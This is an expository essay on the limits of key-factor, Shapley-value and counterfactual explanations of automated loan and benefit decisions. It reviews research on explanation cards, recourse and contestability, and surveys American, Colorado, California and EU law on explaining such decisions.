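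The bank has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of black-box model on a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Besides choosing the method and the baseline, the bank can change the model. In one of their experiments, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but even when they agreed about a person, their Shapley values could differ noticeably. In another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a collection of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. A bank with two equally accurate models can therefore change its explanations by switching models, and nobody could object on grounds of accuracy. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

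A plausible explanation isn't good evidence that the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The Shapley values looked much the same in both cases.

They conclude that complicated black boxes have no unique true reason for their outputs, so an examiner can't establish which of two reasonable explanations is correct. The bank's small rule suggests a slightly different cause of the ambiguity. Anyone can read the rule's full reason for a refusal, yet five baselines gave five correct sets of Shapley values for the same refusal. Explanations of this kind are therefore ambiguous even when a full reason exists, because each one is based on a different comparison.

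An examiner can at least check whether an explanation is true. To test a counterfactual, she submits the altered application and sees whether the bank approves it. But Bordt and colleagues point out that if she can query the model, she has little need for the bank's explanations, because she can test directly whether it treats men and women differently, using cases she chooses. Customers could also pool their outcomes and explanations and look for inconsistencies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this approach requires.

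This is a strong argument against regulators relying on the bank's explanations. It is weaker as advice to the applicant, who can't query the model and may have only the letter. Bordt and colleagues accept that such explanations can, at best, point out some of the factors that contributed to a decision, but they object that in a dispute the bank chooses which ones.

### Explanation cards

Even an honest bank may give an applicant advice that stops working if anything else about her changes. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again in two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that having more than $14,000 wouldn't count against her. She might also assume that the bank gives similar people the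 same advice. With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be wrong.

Their solution is an explanation card, a short text that accompanies the explanation and sets out which conclusions are safe. One of their examples comes from a decision tree trained on historical data about German borrowers. The bank has refused a customer because she has no savings, and it suggests that she save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds four pieces of information:

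- The advice remains valid as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other credit don't affect the prediction.
- Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may lead to another refusal.
- The bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice, if they are under 26½, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks.

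She could hardly have guessed the condition about the checking account. Someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit, and the advice would then no longer be reliable.

The first statement describes a box around the suggested application, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, within which the model approves everyone. The last describes a box around the applicant's own details, within which the model refuses everyone but would approve them after the suggested change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of box is informative even if the model could be any continuous function, whereas a counterfactual without a box is not. If the box is tiny, the advice is of little practical use, but the customer can see its size from the card.

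The same approach works for Shapley values if the bank can guarantee that they vary little within a region. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the applicant scores 0.3. The bank limits how much each feature's share can differ from hers within the region, and these limits add up to 0.2. Each person's shares and the average score add up to that person's score, so everyone in the region must score between 0.1 and 0.5. This is informative because it rules out every model that gives someone in the region a score of, say, 0.9.

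Günther and colleagues also designed a card to help doctors interpret Shapley values from a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor may see on a plot that the Shapley value for age is higher for older patients and conclude that a patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. For one patient, the prediction fell when the researchers raised his age and kept his other features the same, because the Shapley values of those features changed too. The card therefore shows how the predictions for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data change as their ages vary. If these changes cover a wide range, the doctor knows not to use the plot to infer how age would affect a patient's prediction.

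### What the cards cost

A bank has to do extra work for every explanation it puts on a card, but the work is easy with a single decision tree. Each test on the path to an approval sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form the box. To find the similar applicants, a program shifts this box back by the suggested change and keeps the part where the tree's output is a refusal. Text templates can then turn the limits into sentences.

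A neural network has no such path. To guarantee the same outcome throughout a region, the bank would have to solve the kind of problem that makes sufficient sets so slow to compute. It could save time by choosing a very small region, but the customer could hardly use the resulting advice. The examples of counterfactual cards all come from decision trees, where the bank could have shown the customer her own path instead. They show what a good card looks like, but not that a bank could compute one in a reasonable time for an opaque model.

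The heart-disease cards do use opaque models, but they rely on 50 neighbouring patients. The band on the card shows what happened when the researchers varied those patients' ages, and another patient in the same region could fall outside it. This evidence is much easier to produce than a proof and may be enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a plot is misleading, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that the theorem about Shapley values requires.

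Each method and each use also needs its own card, designed for the reader's background. Günther and colleagues find counterfactual cards fairly easy to write for lay people and Shapley value cards more technical. They haven't yet tested whether either kind prevents misunderstandings.

Cards also do not remove the conflict of interest that worries Bordt and colleagues. The bank still decides which counterfactual goes on the card, and it can state every limit correctly but leave out another change that would suit the applicant better.

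## What people can do with key factors

Whether a key-factor explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. A refused applicant may want to correct her records, improve her chances next time, contest the refusal or find out whether the bank discriminated against her. The bank's staff may use the factors to check the model's output before acting on it.

### Correcting wrong data

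To correct an error, the applicant must know what the bank has recorded about her, and a list of factors shows her only the items the bank chose to mention. Suppose she has savings, but the bank has recorded none and cites only the missed payment in its letter. She clears the missed payment and reapplies. She should now get the loan as case 3, but the bank treats her as case 4 and refuses. If the first letter had listed all three problems, she would have noticed the mistake at once.

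Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar problem with counterfactuals. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, an old record or a faulty formula. If the bank tells her what ratio she would need, she can work out her own and see that it is already low enough. But if the bank instead tells her about some other change that would have got her approved, she has no reason to check the ratio. Huang and Grote recommend simply confirming the data with her and rerunning the application if anything is wrong.

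A legal expert's remark supports this. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed experts several explanations of a loan refusal, and the legal expert praised a counterfactual because it let the customer check that her data were correct. But the counterfactual came with a copy of her recorded details, which would have been enough for that check.

Sometimes a system makes mistakes in how it processes accurate records. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of an Australian algorithm used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread people's annual income evenly across the year, so it sent debt notices to seasonal workers who had rightly claimed benefits when they had little or no work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

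### Changing one's situation

An applicant who wants a different outcome next time needs to know a set of changes that would be enough together. A letter can include a true reason for the decision without including such a set. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, either of which makes it ineligible. Given the rules and the application, a language model explains that the family's assets are over the limit. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

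Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the features it mentions would reverse the decision while everything else stayed the same. This requires it to mention at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. The refused loan applicant has two such sets, the missed payment by itself and the lack of both income and savings, so one can check what different letters would do for her:

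| Problems the letter mentions | Result if she fixes all of them |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | refused (case 4) |
| No income, no savings | refused (case 5) |
| Missed payment, no income | approved (case 2) |
| All three | approved (case 1) |

All four letters are true. If she followed the last one, she would do more than she needs to, and either of the last two could mislead her if she thinks fixing one problem is enough.

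Even the length of the list can affect whether it helps. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The procedure ranks lists of a fixed length by the average Shapley value of their features. For the refused applicant, a one-item list would contain only the missed payment and wouldn't help her. A two-item list would add the lack of income or the lack of savings, and fixing both items would get her the loan.

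Standard tests of whether an explanation is faithful can give conflicting results for the one-item list. One test keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the output changes. If removing a problem means replacing it with the favourable value, "missed payment" passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of test has to depend on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs a list that passes the second test.

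Arunkumar V checked how often this problem arises in seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of cases with more than one reason for refusal had no single correct reason that was enough for recourse. In the seventh, the reasons always shared a feature, so any one of them was enough. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they aren't the rates among real applicants.

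Language models wrote 17,859 explanations of these refusals that gave at least one complete and correct reason. In 37% of these cases, the person would have been refused again no matter how she changed the facts the explanation mentioned. Checking whether the reasons were true detected these failures no better than chance, but a strong language model could detect them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The five most capable models gave valid explanations for 92–99% of refusals with several reasons. Models with room for improvement did better when the prompt asked for every rule behind the refusal, a request that a bank could easily add.

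Recourse validity is also a lenient standard. An explanation passes if some change to the features it mentions would work, even if it doesn't identify that change, and it can still rest on the hidden assumptions that Barocas and colleagues found in recourse advice. In the three American benefit systems, facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough to justify between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons. An honest letter would tell these applicants that no change they could reasonably make would reverse the decision.

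### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

Someone who contests a decision wants the bank to reconsider it without her having to change anything about herself first. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation covers contesting decisions and several other purposes.

For Vredenburgh, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This interest matters most in powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Opaque decisions threaten it because people can only guess at the rules.

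One objection is that people who want to hold a decision-maker to account need only some evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and Behm learned from a friend that he had received the lowest score, "red". Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency.

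Most people with the same evidence would probably not have complained. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer turned her down because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer uses the score to judge trustworthiness, or that the score may be a poor measure of trustworthiness. A list of factors can show her that the score counted, but not whether the employer should have used it. Vredenburgh therefore thinks decision-makers owe people the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, which is much more than a list of key factors.

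This could be expensive for the institution, and most people couldn't use a detailed account of a complicated rule. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare systems. For an opaque model, the description could come from a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. Rudin's objection to such approximations applies here, and Vredenburgh accepts that some of the descriptions will be inaccurate. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to comply with the rules.

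Other philosophers reject the right itself. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. According to Huang and Grote, some critics also object that the right would require institutions that use algorithms to be far more transparent than people normally expect businesses or public bodies to be.

### What it takes to contest a decision

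Counterfactuals might seem to answer the worry about cost, because they are usually cheap to produce and easy to understand. Huang and Grote argue that they are still not enough for contesting decisions. Their argument has six steps:

1. A decision is contestable if the person affected has information that she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke or review it.
2. This information doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. It has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review.
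3. What shows this depends on the complaint. The model may have relied on a feature it shouldn't use, applied a pattern that doesn't hold for her, or used wrong data.
4. Every refusal has many true counterfactuals, and most of them don't support any complaint.
5. No standard procedure can pick out the useful ones, because they depend on her circumstances, the law and the model's weaknesses. A decision-maker may also prefer to keep them from her.
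6. So the counterfactual she receives will often not be enough to make the decision contestable.

"Full reasons and key factors" illustrates a pattern that doesn't hold in a particular case with an imagined hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. The model rates a patient, Yaojun, as high risk, and the explanation is that it wouldn't have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. To argue this, he needs to be given the counterfactual about his diet and to know enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

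The standard in Step 2 is low enough that a plain list of factors will sometimes meet it, for instance if the loan applicant has a receipt for the payment she supposedly missed.

Huang and Grote also claim that one counterfactual can't support both advice and a complaint, because advice is about things people can change and complaints are usually about things they can't, such as race or age. This seems right for complaints about discrimination but less so for complaints about wrong data, since advice to reduce her debts would alert Aisha to the bank's mistake.

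Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law, the subject and earlier cases. Behm could then ask whether a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, and a caseworker could suggest the question if he didn't see why it mattered. The limit protects the model and other people's data, but some people will reach it before they find anything. Huang and Grote accept that cost and privacy may count against this remedy in practice.

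In *The explanation dialogues*, experts in European data protection law judged whether existing tools let people contest decisions. State and colleagues approached about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of legal adviser to a bank whose random forest, with an accuracy of 81.5%, had refused one customer correctly and another by mistake, and they assessed explanations of both refusals. Each expert saw a chart of Shapley values for the whole model and two of three kinds of local explanation: Shapley values for the customer, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and if-then rules from the program LORE.

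| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, whole model | 9 | no | no | no |
| Shapley values, one customer | 8 | divided | divided | no |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | mostly no | yes, by a small majority | no |
| If-then rules | 4 | divided | no or undecided | divided |

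Each verdict comes from very few people, and none of them had received a refusal they wanted to fight. Still, even specialists found most of the explanations hard to understand. One specialist thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since they would at least know where to inquire further. That view fits Huang and Grote's low standard.

Explanations can also make people less inclined to contest a decision. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers in Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of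 the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers present this as a way to strengthen trust in courts. But fewer appeals are an improvement only if the people who give up had no good case, and measuring trust in an imaginary ruling can't show whether they did. In an experiment based on a loan-approval game, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people often treated "understandable" decisions as "fair" ones. A bank could therefore reduce complaints about an unfair refusal by sending a letter that explains it clearly.

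### Detecting discrimination

To show discrimination, an applicant has to know that a characteristic such as her sex or race, or a proxy for it, made a difference. A short list of the main factors can easily leave this out. In Huang and Grote's example, the smallest change that would have got a job applicant named Kenji the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to complain that his race made a difference, even though changing it is not the smallest change and it may not be the main reason he was rejected.

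Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough either. A model might reject a woman who isn't white but interview her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex wouldn't change the outcome. The same was true of the loan applicant's missed payment and lack of income. Two characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and five give 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

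Many complaints also concern features that look harmless. If Behm had learned that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness lowered his score but not his ability to do the job. His record from earlier jobs helped him show that ability, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such record.

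One person's explanation also can't show how a model treats a whole group. A model can wrong one woman even if it treats women well on average, and it can put women at a disadvantage without affecting every one of them. Under a rule of thumb that Vredenburgh describes, American regulators treat it as a warning sign in hiring if a protected group's selection rate is 80% or less of the highest group's. If a company hires 20 of every 100 men who apply and 15 of every 100 women, the ratio is 75%, and the company may have to justify its procedure. A rejected woman couldn't work this out from her own letter. Free experts who hear from many applicants could notice such a pattern, which is another reason Vredenburgh wants to provide them.

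The legal experts were similarly doubtful. Most considered both the counterfactuals and the individual Shapley values inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One found it hard to imagine how an individual could productively assess the risk of discrimination.

### Helping a reviewer catch errors

A loan officer who reviews the model's output has to recognise the cases where it is wrong. A list of key factors can help her by showing what the score already takes into account. If she knows that an applicant missed a payment while in hospital, and sees that the missed payment lowered the score, she has a reason to disregard some of that effect. But the list doesn't show whether the model gave the payment the right weight, or what other factors it should have used.

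Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether such lists help in practice. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, two of them about credit. They saw each person's details and the model's score, and decided whether the case was a risk. In some cases they also saw a chart of Shapley values and a verbal summary of the main factors. The researchers compared each of eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation.

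None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Three, including the conditional version, clearly increased participants' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. Participants also did much worse on cases where the model's score was far from the truth. Reviewers are there to catch these cases, though some were probably hard for everyone.

The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. For several versions, the margin of error is wide enough that the explanations could have raised the odds of a correct decision by half. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time without an explanation would then be right about 78% of the time. But the researchers did detect the rise in confidence in the same study, so a bank that asks its staff how helpful they find the explanations could easily get the wrong impression.

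Explanations seem to help when they contain something the reviewer doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of texts, and explanations added little to what they could see for themselves. The paper suggests first observing how well people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. A bank could do this with old applications whose outcomes it knows.

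The form of an explanation may matter too. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw importance scores for the features, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature, similar to the boxes on explanation cards. Only the group that saw ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. But the differences among the three kinds of explanation weren't significant, so this is weak evidence that ranges are better than the other two.

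Participants who saw ranges were no better than the others at predicting the model's output, but they were more willing to rely on the model. This usually helped, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, explanations no longer significantly affected how often people relied on the model.

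## What law and supervisors ask for

American credit law requires a bank to give a refused applicant the key factors in its decision. European law requires something closer to a full reason, though a bank may be able to satisfy it with key factors. None of the main laws on automated decisions explicitly requires a full reason. International principles and financial supervisors often allow firms that can't explain their models to use other safeguards instead, such as testing and human oversight.

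### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The letter that told the applicant only that her score was below the bank's threshold would therefore be illegal in the United States. The lender can put its reasons in the refusal letter or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

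In its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if she can't tell how long would have been enough. The lender has to give only the key factors, but they must be the real ones. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

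The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. It then lists the features where she falls furthest short. The scorecard version of the bank's small rule gives two points for a clean payment record and one each for an income and savings, and an applicant needs three points. If all eight cases are equally common, the comparison looks like this:

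| Points for | Clean record | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of those who just pass (cases 2 and 3) | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The missed payment comes first either way, and income and savings tie for second. Apart from the sign, these shortfalls are the Shapley values of her total points for two baselines. The lender can use either baseline and doesn't have to tell her which, even though the choice can change the list, as it did for Merrick and Taly's borrower from Lending Club.

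An opaque model has no scorecard points to compare. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, so a lender with such a model can try to find the principal reasons with Shapley values. Without a scorecard to check the results against, the lender has to decide for itself whether they are similar enough.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second list when the lender has used a credit score, which usually comes from an outside company. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the lender generally has to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, whereas Regulation B requires the reasons for the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* covers both duties. An applicant might learn from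 one list that high card balances lowered her score, and from the other that the bank refused her because she had just started her job.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons when the real reason isn't on the list.

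The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so a bank that can't identify its principal reasons still can't write the letter the regulation requires. But the bank's lawyers can now argue about how accurate those reasons have to be without facing a contrary official interpretation.

### Colorado and California

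A Colorado law on automated decisions covers jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and public services as well as credit. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Anyone who gets an adverse outcome must receive, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. They can ask for the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable".

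The Act doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to a list of factors. The phrase "principal factors" appears only in the definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the factors behind the output. On the Act's wording alone, the reviewer could learn what counted against the applicant without her being told.

The state's draft rules would change that. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require the notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome. "Your credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "our internal standards" wouldn't. In several ways, the draft goes further than American credit law:

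- If a reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that rejected someone after inferring her social class from her job history and address would have to tell her so.
- If a reason rests on a score, the notice must state the score and the data behind it.
- If one fact led to an automatic refusal, the notice must disclose this.
- If information was missing, the notice must specify what the firm would need to make a decision.

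Under the requirement about automatic refusals, a landlord who used the bank's rule to choose tenants would have to disclose that a missed payment was enough by itself for a refusal. An ordinary list of factors leaves this out. In formal explainability, the missed payment is a sufficient set with one member.

Under the August draft, a firm that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision doesn't comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that employers couldn't use purchased software for employment decisions in Colorado if the vendor can't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. A firm that knows its reasons can still withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant that it is withholding something.

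Colorado's rules would add less for the refused borrower. A lender that sends the notice that federal credit law requires doesn't have to explain its reasons again. Under the draft, it would only have to tell her how to find out about the system, correct her data and ask for a human review. The review may be the most valuable addition, since federal law entitles her to reasons but doesn't require the lender to reconsider.

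The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office circulated a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out objections to parts of the revised draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect, and argued that large firms can't trace every source of data through their suppliers. Crenshaw also opposed giving people their scores on request, arguing that they could use the scores to work out a model's logic.

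Another of Crenshaw's proposals would exempt fixed "if-then" rules and cut-offs because such tools exercise no discretion. The bank's three-feature rule would then fall outside the law, although it is very easy to explain. An applicant who can't see the rule needs an explanation just as much as one assessed by a neural network, even though people chose the rule and can answer for it.

California's rules also start on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's but require more information about how a system works, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A business must explain, on request, how the system processed a person's information to generate its output, including the parameters and the output itself. This is closer to a full reason than a list of principal reasons is. Businesses must also generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to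 someone with the authority to overturn the decision.

A business can avoid these duties by involving a person in each decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A bank that takes this route in good faith gives applicants a human decision-maker instead of an explanation. But there is little reason to expect a reviewer who sees only a score and a short list of factors to catch the model's mistakes, given how reviewers with Shapley values performed in the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

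### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on 27 February 2025.

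The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. CK had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand. After several rounds of proceedings she still had no adequate explanation, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her. The Vienna judges thought she might need the formula and the value the agency had assigned to each of her details.

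The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had reached its decision about her. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. It must do this even if the calculation is complex.

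Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, according to the legal site datenrecht.ch's summary of the ruling. The Court found that neither is concise and intelligible. A bank with a large neural network therefore can't satisfy the GDPR by publishing the network's parameters. If it used the three-feature rule, it could meet the Court's standard by stating that rule in one sentence.

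"The procedure and principles actually applied" sounds like a full reason. But the Court also suggested that the Vienna judges might accept less. They could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A bank with an opaque model could write that the applicant would have got the loan with a clean record and an income, and hope that a court accepts this as the logic involved.

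A court has good reason to hesitate before accepting a single counterfactual as a sufficient explanation. The Court of Justice left the matter to the national judges, and it referred to the *extent* to which a variation in the data would matter, which could require more than one example. Günther and colleagues also proved that a single counterfactual is uninformative about other cases if the model could behave in almost any way. It could still help someone like CK find a mistake in the agency's records.

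The ruling also limits what companies can keep secret. Austrian law had generally excluded access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this blanket exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, but it can't use business secrecy to withhold information from the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. CK might never see the formula, but someone independent of the company could compare it with the explanation she received. Under Colorado's Act, by contrast, the firm first decides what counts as a secret and only has to tell the applicant that it has withheld something.

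The GDPR's right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, lenders could avoid the duty by having an employee approve whatever the score implied. But a bank whose staff genuinely reconsider each case may still fall outside this part of the GDPR.

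### Newer European rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through national implementing laws, closes some of this gap for borrowers. A consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the lender's assessment of her involved automated processing of her data, even if a person made the final decision. The lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision.

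The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes it hard to read "logic" here as either a bare notice or the complete set of formulas, the two extremes Górski feared. The ruling interprets the GDPR, not the directive, but the wording is so similar that national courts will probably read the two in a similar way. Górski thinks customers most need the bank to argue that its decision was right, but neither law requires this.

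Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This is closer to a request for key factors than for the system's logic. The right covers serious adverse decisions that rely on a system the Act lists as high-risk, with some exceptions. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a refused borrower would normally use the GDPR or the directive. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whom an employer rejected after looking at an AI system's ranking, because the GDPR may not treat that as a fully automated decision.

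It isn't clear when people can start to use this right under Article 86. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably already applies. But one could also argue that it has no effect until the rules on which systems count as high-risk apply, and those were postponed too. A company that receives a request before December 2027 will probably take the second view.

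### "Where feasible and useful"

The international principles on AI are more lenient towards firms that can't explain a decision. The best known are in the OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which OECD members and several other countries have adopted. The current text calls on those who develop and use AI to provide, "where feasible and useful", plain information on the data, "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, so that the people affected can understand the output.

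"And/or" means that a firm can give either key factors or something closer to a full reason. A firm that can give neither can rely on "where feasible", and one that decides an explanation wouldn't help can rely on "useful". The original 2019 text had no such qualification. It called for people to be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and the logic behind it. The OECD rewrote this passage in 2024, partly to take account of generative AI.

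The revised text keeps a separate item on information that enables people to challenge an output, and the words "where feasible and useful" don't apply to that item. So a bank that can't explain its model should still give the applicant information they can use to challenge the decision, such as a copy of the data it used.

The European Commission's expert group on AI made a broader exception in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wrote that it is not always possible to explain why a model generated an output "and what combination of input factors contributed to that". It calls such models black boxes and recommends other measures for them, such as keeping records that let people trace and audit the system, and being open about what it can do. The group says that how much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong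 output would be.

This passage treats the applicant's two questions as equally hard to answer. The group may well be right that nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produced an output. But anyone who can run the model can change an input and see what happens, and LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods existed before the group published its guidelines. The weaknesses of these methods are reasons to check an explanation carefully, but they don't show that a bank cannot find out which factors made a difference.

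### What supervisors might accept instead

Financial supervisors want explanations partly because a bank that relies on a faulty model can lose money or treat customers unlawfully, and they expect banks to manage this "model risk". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from five countries. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but most implied it, for instance by requiring boards to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them and independent staff to check that the models were conceptually sound.

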